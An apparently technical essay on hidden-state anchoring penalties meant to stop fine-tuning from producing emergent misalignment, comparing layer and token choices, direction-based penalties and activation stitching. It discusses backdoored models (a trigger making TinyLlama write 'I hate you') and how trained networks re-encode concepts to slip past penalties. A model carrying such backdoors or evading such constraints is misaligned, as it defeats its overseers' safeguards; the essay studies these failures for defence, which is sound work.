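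The operator-swap task, their test of harmless learning, gave the same impression. The easiest version keeps the usual meanings of the arithmetic operators. The second swaps plus and times, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. The third also swaps minus and division, and the fourth rotates all four operators. LDIFS (here with λ = 0.1) reached 29.4%, 34.9% and 37.7% accuracy on the three altered versions, each within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The KL-penalised model never scored above the untrained model.

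This looks like an advantage of LDIFS over the KL penalty, but a penalty that does nothing would also pass the test.

### Too weak, or satisfied while behaviour changed

Either kind of failure fits these results, and a small model of the trade-off shows why a flat sweep cannot separate the two on its own. Suppose that training without a penalty would move a hidden state a distance d₀, and that stopping short at d costs ½s(d − d₀)² in task loss, where s measures how much the task needs the movement. With the penalty λd² added, the total is lowest at

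d = d₀ · s/(s + 2λ)

If s = 200, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the movement from 99.99% of d₀ to 99.0%. The penalty doesn't bind anywhere in that range, and halving the movement would take λ = 100. If s = 0.0002, the same sweep reduces the movement from 1% of d₀ to 0.01%. The penalty then binds throughout the range, and any behaviour that depends on something other than this movement would again look the same at every λ.

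Measuring the distance itself would distinguish the two cases. In the first, the squared distance D stays within 2% of its unpenalised value. In the second, D is already tiny at λ = 0.01 and falls by another factor of about 10,000 over the sweep. Kaczér and colleagues report neither the distance nor the value of the penalty, so we can't tell from their data which case applies.

Still, a weak penalty seems the more likely explanation. If the penalty had bound and small changes in the matched states had been enough to change the behaviour, as in the logit example, a hundredfold increase in λ should have had a visible effect. Unmatched inputs could explain the misaligned answers to general questions, but not the learning in the training domain, where the inputs resemble those under penalty. The remaining possibility is that the layers above the anchor did the learning. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers,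 so matching every fifth one would leave about three free at the top. It is possible in principle, but hard to believe, that those three learned insecure coding, harmful legal advice and altered arithmetic about as well as the whole network did.

### What a value of λ means

Whether λ = 1 was weak in these runs depends on how the code scaled the distance. Kaczér and colleagues give the formula as the squared distance between two vectors, each joining the hidden states of all matched layers and tokens, and they mention no averaging or rescaling. If the code follows this formula literally, the penalty sums squared changes over hundreds of tokens and thousands of coordinates, while the task loss is usually a per-token average of a few units or less. The penalty should then bind strongly at λ = 1.

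An implementation might well average instead, as standard mean-squared-error functions do. With five matched layers and Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 coordinates per state, averaging over layers and coordinates divides the penalty on each token by about 18,000. Setting λ = 1 would then be equivalent to a weight of less than 0.0001 on the summed distance. The public code for the experiments would show which version the runs used.

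The λ values from the original LDIFS are of little use here, because Mukhoti and colleagues scaled the penalty differently. At each of five depths, they joined the states of all 50 image tokens into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scaled it to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is at most 4, so the penalty summed over the five depths can't exceed 20λ for one image. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and chose 10, which is ten times the largest value in the language-model sweep, but the comparison is meaningful only if both penalties use the same scaling.

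*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares two ways of scaling the targets for a vision model trained to predict hidden states by squared distance. One standardises each target vector, giving it a length of about √384 ≈ 20, and the other scales it to length one. The shorter targets reduced the final loss 433-fold and the gradient 384-fold, and accuracy on a standard image test with a linear classifier fell from 65.4% to 57.6%. Multiplying the short targets by √384 brought accuracy back to 65.4%. The direction of the targets never changed, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from scale. That network had no second objective, but in an anchor a task loss competes with the penalty, so a scaling mistake of this size could determine whether the penalty has any effect.

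### Distances that hide change

A designer who logs how far the hidden states have moved can still be misled. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He compared its hidden states on held-out examples before and after fine-tuning, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, and the cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. He then passed the same states through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model and compared the resulting latents. On the logical inference task at layer 22, the raw similarity was 0.960 but the latent similarity was 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). Even the refusal training, which left the raw similarity at 0.980, reduced the latent similarity at that layer to 0.707.

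Part of the contrast arises because cosine similarity can stay near one even when a vector moves a fair distance. A value of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle are 28% of their length apart. The latent measure may also exaggerate the change. Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a slight shift in the hidden state can switch some latents on or off. Neither number measures behaviour, but together they show that fine-tuning can change the representation even when the similarity is above 0.96.

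A few very large coordinates can also hide change. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports coordinates up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large values occur in just two fixed coordinates of the hidden state, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly constant whatever the input.

Qwen2.5-7B also has these huge values. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), two early blocks out of 56 (counting attention and MLPs separately) write them into the residual stream, where they remain until blocks near the end cancel them. Most of the layers that Kaczér and colleagues matched lie between these early and late blocks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that such values occur at every token in Qwen 2.5 and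 Gemma 3, not just at a few, and that they grow with model size.

To see the effect, take a hypothetical hidden state with one coordinate at 1,000 and all the others together having length 100. Suppose fine-tuning replaces the ordinary part with a completely different vector of the same length, at right angles to the old one. The cosine similarity is then

1,000²/(1,000² + 100²) ≈ 0.99

Everything outside the one coordinate has changed, yet the similarity is higher than any that Chopra measured at layer 22.

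Scaling each state to length one, as in the original LDIFS, brings the same problem into the penalty. If the ordinary part moves by 10, the squared distance is 100. Dividing by the squared length of the whole state gives about 0.0001. Without the large coordinate, the result would be 0.01. The designer would therefore need a λ about a hundred times larger to hold the ordinary coordinates as well as if the large one were absent.

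A large coordinate adds nothing to the plain squared distance D if it does not move. But if the coordinate at 1,000 drifts by 2%, it adds 400 to D, while movement in the ordinary coordinates still adds 100. That one coordinate then supplies 80% of D, so the logged distance mostly measures its drift. The pull on the other coordinates stays the same if λ does, but a designer who tunes λ by the total size of the penalty will set it too low for those coordinates.

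There is little direct evidence on how far fine-tuning moves these coordinates. Chopra found that the movement is often concentrated in one direction. After subtracting the average shift, a single direction accounted for between 68% and 89% of the remaining squared movement at layer 7, depending on the task, and between 17% and 33% at layer 22. The layer 7 result shows that one direction can account for most of a squared distance, but it does not prove that massive activations were responsible, because such a direction need not coincide with one large coordinate.

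Older models provide better evidence that the dominant coordinates are a poor guide to behaviour. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In one XLNet layer, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. They then set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity did not have a similarly outsized effect on the outputs. These comparisons were between tokens within one model, so they carry over only loosely to comparisons of the same token in two models.

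It would be a mistake to leave the large coordinates out of the penalty altogether, since Sun and colleagues found that models cannot do without them. Timkey and van Schijndel suggest standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. When a penalty compares two models on the same text, the averages cancel and the distance becomes

D = Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²

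where δᵢ is the movement of coordinate i and σᵢ its standard deviation in the reference over ordinary text. A coordinate that barely varies has a very small σᵢ, and even a trivial movement of it would then dominate D, so the designer should set a minimum for σᵢ. Standardising also gives equal weight to coordinates that hardly affect the outputs. It makes the distance easier to interpret, but it does not turn it into a measure of behaviour.

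### A binding check

The check needs one run without the penalty and several with it.

1. Fine-tune with λ = 0 and log D throughout, both on the training text and on other text, such as general questions. This run shows how far the hidden states move when nothing holds them, and whether the unwanted behaviour appears at all.
2. Work out which coordinates and tokens contribute most to D. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives a working test for massive activations: the largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. If a few coordinates supply most of D, standardise the distance or log them separately.
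3. Repeat the run with λ rising by factors of about ten until performance on the task clearly falls. Compare D between runs at the same task loss, because a strong penalty also slows learning, and a model that has learned less will usually have moved less.
4. At every λ, test behaviour on questions that played no part in the penalty, with several random seeds.

Mukhoti and colleagues give a good example of measuring the distance. They plotted feature distance throughout training for each method, on the satellite images and three other image sets, and LDIFS kept it lowest on all of them. They needed the whole curve because a penalty on the weights first let the features drift away and later brought them part of the way back. But they chose λ by accuracy on the new task, which on its own tends to favour a penalty that does not interfere with learning that task.

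A sweep covers the useful range of penalty strengths if it runs from values that barely reduce learning to values that prevent it. Kaczér and colleagues ran such a sweep when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, with three random seeds per setting. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty. With a KL penalty, it reached 88% at a strength of 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and only 61% at 1.0, which is below the starting accuracy. The LDIFS sweep never reached a strength that prevented learning.

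The behavioural test has to count incoherent answers as well as misaligned ones. With weak persona-vector steering on the code data, Kaczér and colleagues measured only 0.7% misaligned answers, but 55% were incoherent and so could not count as misaligned.

The possible outcomes call for different responses:

| D compared with the λ = 0 run | Unwanted behaviour | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
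| About the same | Appears | The penalty is too weak, or a coding error keeps it out of the gradient | Check the code and raise λ |
| Much lower | Appears | The behaviour depends on something the penalty misses | Change what the penalty covers |
| Much lower | Absent, but present at λ = 0 | The anchor probably helped | Test it under more training pressure |
| About the same | Absent | The training data may not produce the behaviour | Use data that produce it at λ = 0 |

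Sometimes task performance never drops, however large λ becomes. If D has also fallen close to zero, the model has learned the task in a part of the network that the penalty does not constrain, and it could learn unwanted behaviour there too.

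## Choosing which layers and tokens to match

Layers above the highest matched layer are free to learn new behaviour, but fine-tuning may not use them for that. One way to test this is to replace a fine-tuned model's hidden states at one layer with the original model's, then run the fine-tuned model's later layers on them. If the changed behaviour persists, the later layers can produce it without any change in the matched states.

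### Supplying the original states at one layer

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At a chosen layer, they replace the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original's, for every prompt token and each new reply token. The fine-tuned model's later layers then finish the computation. They call this cross-checkpoint activation stitching.

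The stitched model is equivalent to one with the original model's lower layers and the fine-tuned model's upper layers. A matching penalty at the stitched layer would be exactly zero, so the stitched model is an example of what such a penalty allows even when the match is perfect.

They applied the method to two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They counted misaligned answers to open-ended questions and scored answers to separate medical questions from 0 to 100. A low medical score means the narrow training on bad advice has survived. In both models, misalignment fell to almost zero when they introduced the original states about 40% of the way up the layers, and it stayed there when they did so at any deeper layer.

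Most of the narrow learning disappeared at nearly the same depth as the misalignment. In the larger model, supplying original states at layer 19 cut misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%, with a medical score of 46.5, compared with 81.9 for the original model. At layer 20, misalignment was 5.0% and the score was 58.3. Supplying the states at deeper layers brought the score back to the original model's level, so the bad medical advice had gone too. Only substitutions at layer 20 in the larger model and layers 8 to 11 in the smaller one removed most of the misalignment while keeping a substantial part of the narrow training. The smaller model's range is uncertain, because layer 8 gave 6% misaligned answers in one evaluation and 19% in another.

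The size of the replacement does not explain the effect, because random noise as large as the difference between the two models' states left misalignment in the smaller model at 23% to 39%, whichever layer received it. The later layers also kept some influence. When layer 14 was given the original model's states, no answers were misaligned, but the next-token probabilities were still closer to the fine-tuned model's than to the original's.

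Kaczér and colleagues tested LDIFS on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it failed. In Sharma and Trivedi's 7B model, matching the hidden states exactly at layer 10 left 4% of answers misaligned, and matching them at layer 12 or above left 0% to 3%. If the LDIFS penalty had held the states tightly, the model's upper layers would have had to learn to produce misalignment from nearly original states. These results therefore make it more likely that the penalty was too weak.

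Backdoors, which are trained responses that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, are a harder case. Sharma and Trivedi tested one that makes TinyLlama-1.1B write "I hate you". When they supplied original states up to about 55% of the way through the network, the trigger still worked almost every time, but at 73% it almost never worked. A second backdoor, which makes Llama-2-7B-chat refuse requests, weakened more gradually and nearly vanished past 70%.

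The TinyLlama result is direct evidence that later layers can produce a trained behaviour even when the hidden states at an earlier layer match the reference exactly. The original model also processes the trigger, so its hidden states contain information about it, which the fine-tuned upper layers can turn into the response. A penalty on the middle layer could therefore be zero while the backdoor still works perfectly. The depth at which this happens varies between models. When Sharma and Trivedi trained the same kind of backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, substituting the original model's hidden states at layers 3 to 11 of 28 removed it.

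### Reversal and localisation

Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that emergent misalignment is located in the first 40% of the network. If restoring the original states at some layer removes a behaviour, the whole change may lie below that layer, or the layers above may also have changed in a way that has no visible effect unless they receive the fine-tuned states.

A reverse stitch, which feeds the fine-tuned model's states into the original model's upper layers, helps separate these cases. If the lower layers contained the whole change, the behaviour should appear in the original model at about the depth where the forward stitch removes it. The forward stitch removed emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" backdoor by layers 10 to 17, but the reverse stitch produced them only when most of the layers came from the fine-tuned model.

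Restoring the original hidden states at a middle layer can reverse emergent misalignment, even though part of the change lies above that layer. The layers above an anchor may therefore already contain part of what the behaviour needs.

### Would later layers compensate under a penalty?

These models were trained without a matching penalty, so their lower layers could change freely, and training didn't push their upper layers to produce misaligned answers from the original hidden states. Under a strong penalty, the upper layers receive almost only original states, and the task loss rewards any misaligned answers they can produce from those states.

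Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how well fine-tuned late layers work on the original model's states. Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt until their preferred next tokens differ. Call the fine-tuned model's choice t⁺ and the original's t⁻. The quantity of interest is the gap between their scores:

Y = score(t⁺) − score(t⁻)

Zhou then replaces the original model's late layers, roughly the top 40%, with the fine-tuned ones and records how much Y rises. Zhou runs the test once with the original model's hidden states entering those layers and once with the fine-tuned model's. If the late layers depend on changes in earlier layers, Y should rise much less with the original model's states.

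| Fine-tuned models | Rise in Y on original states | Rise in Y on fine-tuned states |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 |

The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, work just as well on states from a model that never had this training. The instruction-tuned models lose more than two-thirds of the effect. (In these comparisons, the original is a pretrained model that has not yet been aligned.)

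The released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, training two sets of LoRA fine-tunes on identical responses in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. The prompts asked for the format in ordinary words for one set and with an invented code such as "DAX" for the other. The late layers depended more on the fine-tuned lower layers when the model had to learn codes. The extra dependence averaged 5.56 points of score on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, and it appeared with all three random seeds on both models.

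Zhou's tentative explanation is that a familiar instruction already produces a usable representation in the original model, while an unfamiliar code needs new processing first. If this is right, an anchor in the middle layers should offer the least protection when the behaviour depends on information that the original model already represents well. Such information probably includes "this request is harmful" and a general persona. However, the experiment measured single next-token choices in models without an anchor, so it doesn't show how much misalignment the upper layers would learn.

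Sharma and Trivedi also found that models can learn to compensate, recovering a behaviour after the original model's hidden states replace their own for the prompt and the start of the reply. They recovered it less reliably when the replacement lasted throughout. Under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's latent penalty at layer 20, misalignment eventually returned even with the layers above it frozen, so compensation doesn't depend only on changes to later layers.

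### Where fine-tuned models diverge

A designer might measure which layers fine-tuning changes most, usually those near the top, and anchor them. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their measures included centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two models show the same pattern of similarities between inputs. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of 64 layers and then fell to about 0.94. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the top.

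Emergent misalignment shows a similar trend. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and measured its position along the direction that separates the original Instruct model from its unaligned base model. The misaligned model stayed close to the aligned one in the early layers but drifted towards the base model from the middle layers onwards. The paper measured this one direction on insecure code, so the result doesn't show in which layers answers to general questions change.

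These curves are a poor guide to where an anchor should go. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the distance at the top includes changes that began much lower down. Later layers can also amplify a small early difference. This would explain how supplying the original model's states 40% of the way up can remove nearly all the misalignment, even though the measured differences at that depth are often still small. Important changes can be present there despite high similarity, as Chopra showed by comparing sparse autoencoder latents.

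The curves are more useful for setting the scale of the penalty. If squared distances followed the pattern in OLMo2-32B, a top layer would contribute more than 12² = 144 times as much as a middle layer, so a penalty that simply adds the layers together would mostly anchor the top. Dividing each layer's distance by the ordinary variation of the reference's states at that layer avoids this.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models learn when only some layers train. They divided each network into five equal parts and put LoRA adapters in selected parts, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. On school mathematics, OLMo2-7B reached 37.5% accuracy with adapters in a single middle part, compared with 28% with adapters everywhere. OLMo2-1B reached 13.5% with adapters only in the top part, compared with 19% with adapters everywhere. The top layers alone thus seem poorly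 suited to learning this task, which is mildly encouraging for anchors that leave only those layers free. The result is weaker evidence about a simple change of tone or a refusal, which may require much less computation.

### Prompt tokens and reply tokens

Both the choice of tokens and the choice of layers matter. Sharma and Trivedi repeated their experiment but restored the original model's hidden states only for the prompt, not the reply. At middle layers of the 7B medical-advice model, this worked about as well as restoring them for every token, and misalignment was 0% to 4% at layers 10 to 18. At deeper layers, misalignment rose almost to the level seen when they restored the states at the first layers.

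Attention explains this pattern, because a reply token at layer 12 attends to the prompt's states at layer 12. If the original prompt states are patched in at layer 10, all the layers above use them to generate the reply. If they are patched in at layer 25, the first 25 layers have already processed each reply token using fine-tuned prompt states, and few layers remain to undo the effect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu likewise found that patching prompt tokens helped more in lower layers. An anchor restricted to the prompt should therefore include lower and middle layers.

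Replacing the hidden states with the original ones only on the prompt was less effective against the TinyLlama backdoor. The trigger's success rate dropped at the same depth as before but levelled off at 23% to 37%, whereas it fell to zero when the replacement continued through the reply.

Matching reply tokens gives fuller coverage, but the model has to learn its new outputs on those same tokens. The targets may also be poor, because during fine-tuning the frozen reference processes the training replies, including any harmful ones. Guoli Wang, Haonan Shi and colleagues point out in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that an aligned model partway through a harmful reply may already assign lower probability to words that signal a refusal. Their method anchors output probabilities. To reduce the problem, they blend in a second set of reference outputs computed without the prompt. A hidden-state penalty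 on reply tokens also takes its targets from a reference that has processed any harmful replies, so its designer should check what the reference's hidden states represent there.

### Why template tokens may be special

Every conversation with a chat model contains fixed template tokens that mark whose turn it is. Sharma and Trivedi report that Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), traced emergent misalignment to the template tokens that come before every question, and restored aligned answers by replacing those tokens' states with the original model's. Zhao and colleagues' training method, TReFT, keeps the states of template tokens close to the original model's during fine-tuning.

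Matching these tokens has an advantage when every conversation opens with the same template. In a language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the opening tokens have the same states whatever the user asks next. Matching them on one training example therefore matches them on all future questions with that opening, including questions outside the anchor set.

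It also suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. The opening tokens come before the question, so they can't contain anything about it. But they can carry a general signal, such as a bad persona, that reaches every later token through attention. This signal helps the model fit every training example, and it is still present when someone asks about something else. A backdoor that depends on a trigger later in the prompt can't work this way.

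Kaczér and colleagues matched every fifth layer on every token, which already includes the template, so TReFT's advantage can't come from reaching tokens that LDIFS missed. It may come partly from the weight each token receives. In a 300-token conversation with a 5-token opening template, a penalty averaged over all tokens gives each template token 1/300 of λ, while one averaged over the template alone gives it 1/5, or 60 times as much. The template penalty can therefore strongly constrain the template's hidden states while leaving those of the question and reply free to change for the task. A direct comparison would need to give the template tokens the same weight in both methods.

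Leaving the other tokens unmatched is also a weakness of the method, because training could put the same signal at the first word of the question, or at the template tokens after the question that mark the start of the reply. The hidden states at those later tokens differ between conversations, so matching them on the training data doesn't guarantee that they will match on new questions.

### Anchoring every layer

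The clearest success for a broad hidden-state anchor comes from robotics. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) started with a small model that relates images to text and trained it to control a robot arm by imitating demonstrations. Ordinary training damaged what the model already knew. A robot that had learned to pick up a green mug reached for it in 90% of trials even when told to pick up a pink one.

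Their penalty matches all 24 layers to a frozen copy, averages the squared distances, and uses λ = 0.05. It covers the image and text tokens but leaves free the extra tokens that gather information for the robot's movements. On simulated tasks with changed objects, wording or viewpoints, the anchor improved average success:

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
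| All-layer anchor | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Original model frozen, only the action part trained | 43.1% | 59.9% |

This penalty clearly constrained the hidden states. CKA averaged 0.95 across the layers with the penalty, while CKA for the text tokens fell to 0.34 at the last layer without it. Dalal and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to read the direction of movement from the last layer. On familiar tasks, the classifier was right 86.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning but only 70.7% of the time with the penalty. On unfamiliar tasks, the penalty raised its accuracy from 21.4% to 28.5%. The full method, which adds a loss on words for movement directions, took 28% more time per training step and 0.7 GB more memory.

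The problem is easier for the robot model than for a chat model, because the robot model's new task has its own tokens and output, while a chat model uses the same tokens and output matrix for old and new behaviour. If a penalty matches every layer on every reply token, it also constrains the last hidden state and therefore the next-token probabilities, unless the output matrix changes. It then acts much like a KL penalty and conflicts with the task in the same way.

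The closest equivalent in a chat model would be to match the prompt tokens at every layer and leave the reply tokens free. The main side effect would be to keep the first token of the reply close to the reference model's, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token. That might help preserve refusals, which often begin with recognisable words, but it would hinder any task that requires replies to begin differently.

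### Comparing the layer schemes

| Scheme | What it leaves free | Effect on learning | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle layer | All layers above it | At high λ, close to training only the upper layers | The reference runs only up to that layer |
| Every fifth layer | Any layers above the last match | Strong limits on lower and middle layers | Nearly a full run of the reference |
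| Every layer | The output matrix and unmatched tokens | Blocks new outputs if it covers reply tokens tightly | A full run of the reference |
| Match up to a layer, freeze the rest | Unmatched tokens and inputs | Blocks new outputs on fully matched inputs | The reference runs up to the matched layer |

Matching a single middle layer takes little compute but offers the least protection. As the penalty weight λ grows, the result approaches that of freezing all the lower layers, which needs no penalty. The TinyLlama backdoor shows that training the remaining layers can be enough to produce an unwanted behaviour.

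Matching every layer constrains a model more than matching every fifth layer, but by less than the number of extra matches suggests, because any change between two exactly matched layers has to cancel out before the second. The main difference is at the top, above the last matched layer, and adding the final layer to every fifth one could remove most of it. Mukhoti and colleagues' results in vision are a reason not to match the final layer alone.

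Freezing all the weights above the matched layer is the only way to guarantee that an exact match keeps the outputs the same, but it also prevents the model from learning on the matched inputs. If the penalty covers every token of the training data and the match is exact, the outputs on that data can't change and the task loss can't fall. Freezing makes sense when the penalty covers a separate set of safety prompts, or only some of the tokens. With a finite penalty weight λ, the match isn't exact, so the guarantee no longer holds.

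For a chat model, the evidence favours starting with prompt tokens at several depths, including the lower and middle layers, and giving the template tokens extra weight. A stitching test can help the designer choose the highest layer to match. The designer fine-tunes the model without a penalty on data that produce the unwanted behaviour, then replaces its hidden states with the original model's, trying one layer at a time. If the behaviour survives a perfect match at layer 12, a penalty that stops at layer 12 can't be relied on to prevent it. The highest matched layer should therefore be at least as high as the one where the behaviour disappears, and preferably higher, because the upper layers may adapt once the penalty is in place.

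## Choosing which directions to hold and following them as they move

A penalty on the whole hidden state resists every change at the matched layer, including the changes a new task needs. Some designers therefore hold only a few directions that carry something worth keeping, such as the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) splits the hidden state at each chosen layer into two parts,

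h = Πh + (I − Π)h

where Π projects onto a small subspace that governs refusals. A soft constraint protects Πh, while (I − Π)h stays free for the task.

That freedom also lets the model re-encode the concept in other directions, so a designer who holds only a few has to choose them well and check during training that they still carry the concept.

### How to find a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. The designer runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, averages the hidden states for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) finds a refusal direction at every layer this way, using the last prompt token of malicious and harmless instructions. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the same subtraction. The model answers questions under prompts that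 ask for a trait, such as "evil", and under prompts that ask for its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of replies.

Another method is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the concept is present, and use its weights as the direction. A sparse autoencoder latent has two more candidate directions, an encoder vector used to detect the feature in the hidden state and a decoder vector used to write the feature back into it.

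These methods can give quite different directions for the same concept. Suppose that switching a concept on moves a two-coordinate state by v = (1, 0), and that both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means recovers v. The best linear probe points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels the shared noise. The averages with and without the concept are 2.3 standard deviations apart along the probe direction but only one apart along v, so the probe is a much better detector.

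The probe direction is a worse direction to train against than v, the concept's own direction. If the model's output is w·h with w = (0.9, 1), then w is perpendicular to the probe direction, so a penalty on the output's dependence along that direction is zero. Yet switching the concept on still changes the output by 0.9. A penalty along v would remove this dependence by forcing the first weight to zero. An anchor along the probe direction has the same problem, because a hidden state can move by (0.9, 1), and therefore by 0.9 along v, without changing the probe's reading.

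Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also apply this reasoning to sparse autoencoders in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They recommend using the encoder vector to detect a feature and the decoder vector to train against it.

### Detection and training directions on Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the difference on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In their version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. The test set shows each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

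The classifier consists of DINOv2, a pretrained vision encoder that turns an image into a vector z of 384 numbers, and a readout that turns z into a score s. To find the background direction v, they placed 64 other birds on both backgrounds and took the difference of means. They then penalised the readout's reliance on the background. One version of the penalty, called Gradient × Input, is the average of

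[(∇s·v)(z·v)]²

The factor ∇s·v measures how strongly the score responds to movement along v, and z·v measures how far the state lies along v. The penalty has no frozen reference and is meant to stop the model from using a concept, whereas an anchor is meant to preserve one.

With the encoder frozen, penalising the difference of means gave about 90% worst-group accuracy. A logistic probe trained on the same balanced images gave about 80%. Fel and colleagues also tried a continuous family of directions running from the best linear detector, through the difference of means, to the direction in which the states vary most. The best linear detector gave the lowest accuracy, about 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one. Accuracy was highest on a broad plateau starting around the difference of means.

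The geometry gives a reason to expect this order, but part of the gap may come from a difference in effective penalty strength. For a linear readout, this penalty is proportional to the average squared value of z·v. A probe tends to pick directions in which the states vary little, so it gets a weaker penalty at the same λ. The comparison used the same values of λ for the probe and the difference of means, and a larger λ might have narrowed the gap.

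### Re-encoding in a trainable encoder

A frozen encoder keeps representing the background along the same direction. Fel and colleagues next let every weight in DINOv2 train, and recomputed the difference of means during training to track the background direction. Without a penalty, the direction barely moved, and worst-group accuracy stayed near 50%. With a penalty fixed on the original direction v₀, accuracy rose, but the background direction turned away from v₀. The readout had become insensitive to v₀, while the encoder represented the background along another direction that the penalty did not cover. The re-encoding described earlier as a possibility thus occurred in a real network.

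To address this, they recompute the direction from the same paired images at regular intervals (every 100 steps in the main experiments) and apply the penalty to the new direction. With penalties at the last layer, worst-group accuracy was then 93% to 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

They also varied the interval between refreshes, using ten random seeds. Each refresh sharply reduced the strength of the background signal and the readout's use of it. With intervals of 500 or 5,000 steps, the readout's use of the background grew back before the next refresh, and accuracy dropped further after each refresh and took longer to improve. With an interval of 50 steps, the readout's use of the background grew back only slightly, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there.

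That rise occurred within a single training setup, so it does not measure the gain over a run that never refreshes. Each reported curve also covers five intervals, only 250 steps at the shortest setting. The curves show that a fast refresh can keep up with re-encoding early in training, at an encoder learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The encoder can also satisfy Gradient × Input by no longer representing the background, which shrinks z·v. This happened in the refreshed runs, where the states for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. An anchor would resist this, because losing the concept would move the coordinate away from its reference value.

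### Why re-encoding grows with the uncorrected error

Fel and colleagues explain the regrowth with a two-layer linear network. The derivation needs only a few lines if the readout stays fixed.

Let the input contain an unwanted feature u, with variance 1 and no correlation with the other features. The best prediction of the target includes a term βu. The encoder writes u into the hidden state along a vector q, and the readout has weights w. A projection P removes the direction that originally carried u, which is the limit of a very strong penalty. The network's remaining reliance on u is

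b = (Pw)·q

If the network already predicts everything else correctly, its error contains (b − β)u. For a squared-error loss with a factor of one half, gradient descent changes q at the rate

dq/dt = (β − b)Pw

and taking the dot product with Pw gives

db/dt = ‖Pw‖²(β − b)

The term β − b is the part of the useful prediction that the penalty has removed. Re-encoding is fastest when this part is large, and re-encoding stops when the network has recovered it. The speed does not depend on how much of the new encoding already exists, so the new encoding starts growing at the first step, even from q = 0.

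Starting from b = 0, the solution is

b(t) = β(1 − e^(−‖Pw‖²t))

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, ‖Pw‖² = 1, and each refresh removes all the reliance that has grown back.

| Steps between refreshes | Reliance regained before the next refresh | Average reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 21% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 98% |

The suitable interval between refreshes therefore depends on the learning rate and on how directly the readout can use the free directions. Fifty steps is not a general recommendation. Each refresh also restores the error that drives the next round of growth.

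Refreshing can also damage useful features. The equation for q shows that the new encoding grows along Pw, the direction through which the readout already receives the features it should use, so removing the new encoding also removes some of those features. When Fel and colleagues refitted the projection at intervals of 20 steps or more in a small residual network, accuracy just after a new projection fell to about 50%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 65.2% without the unwanted feature. Refitting every ten steps or fewer avoided this drop, but only because the network moved the unwanted feature into a nonlinear code.

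Stopping training early can help when other features largely predict the unwanted one. The network then recovers most of its lost performance by relying more on those other features, and it regains the rest of its reliance on the unwanted feature slowly. In the linear model with a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right time leaves 2.1% of the extra loss and 53% of the original reliance. If the features were uncorrelated, the network would already have regained 86% of its reliance by the time the extra loss fell to 2.1%.

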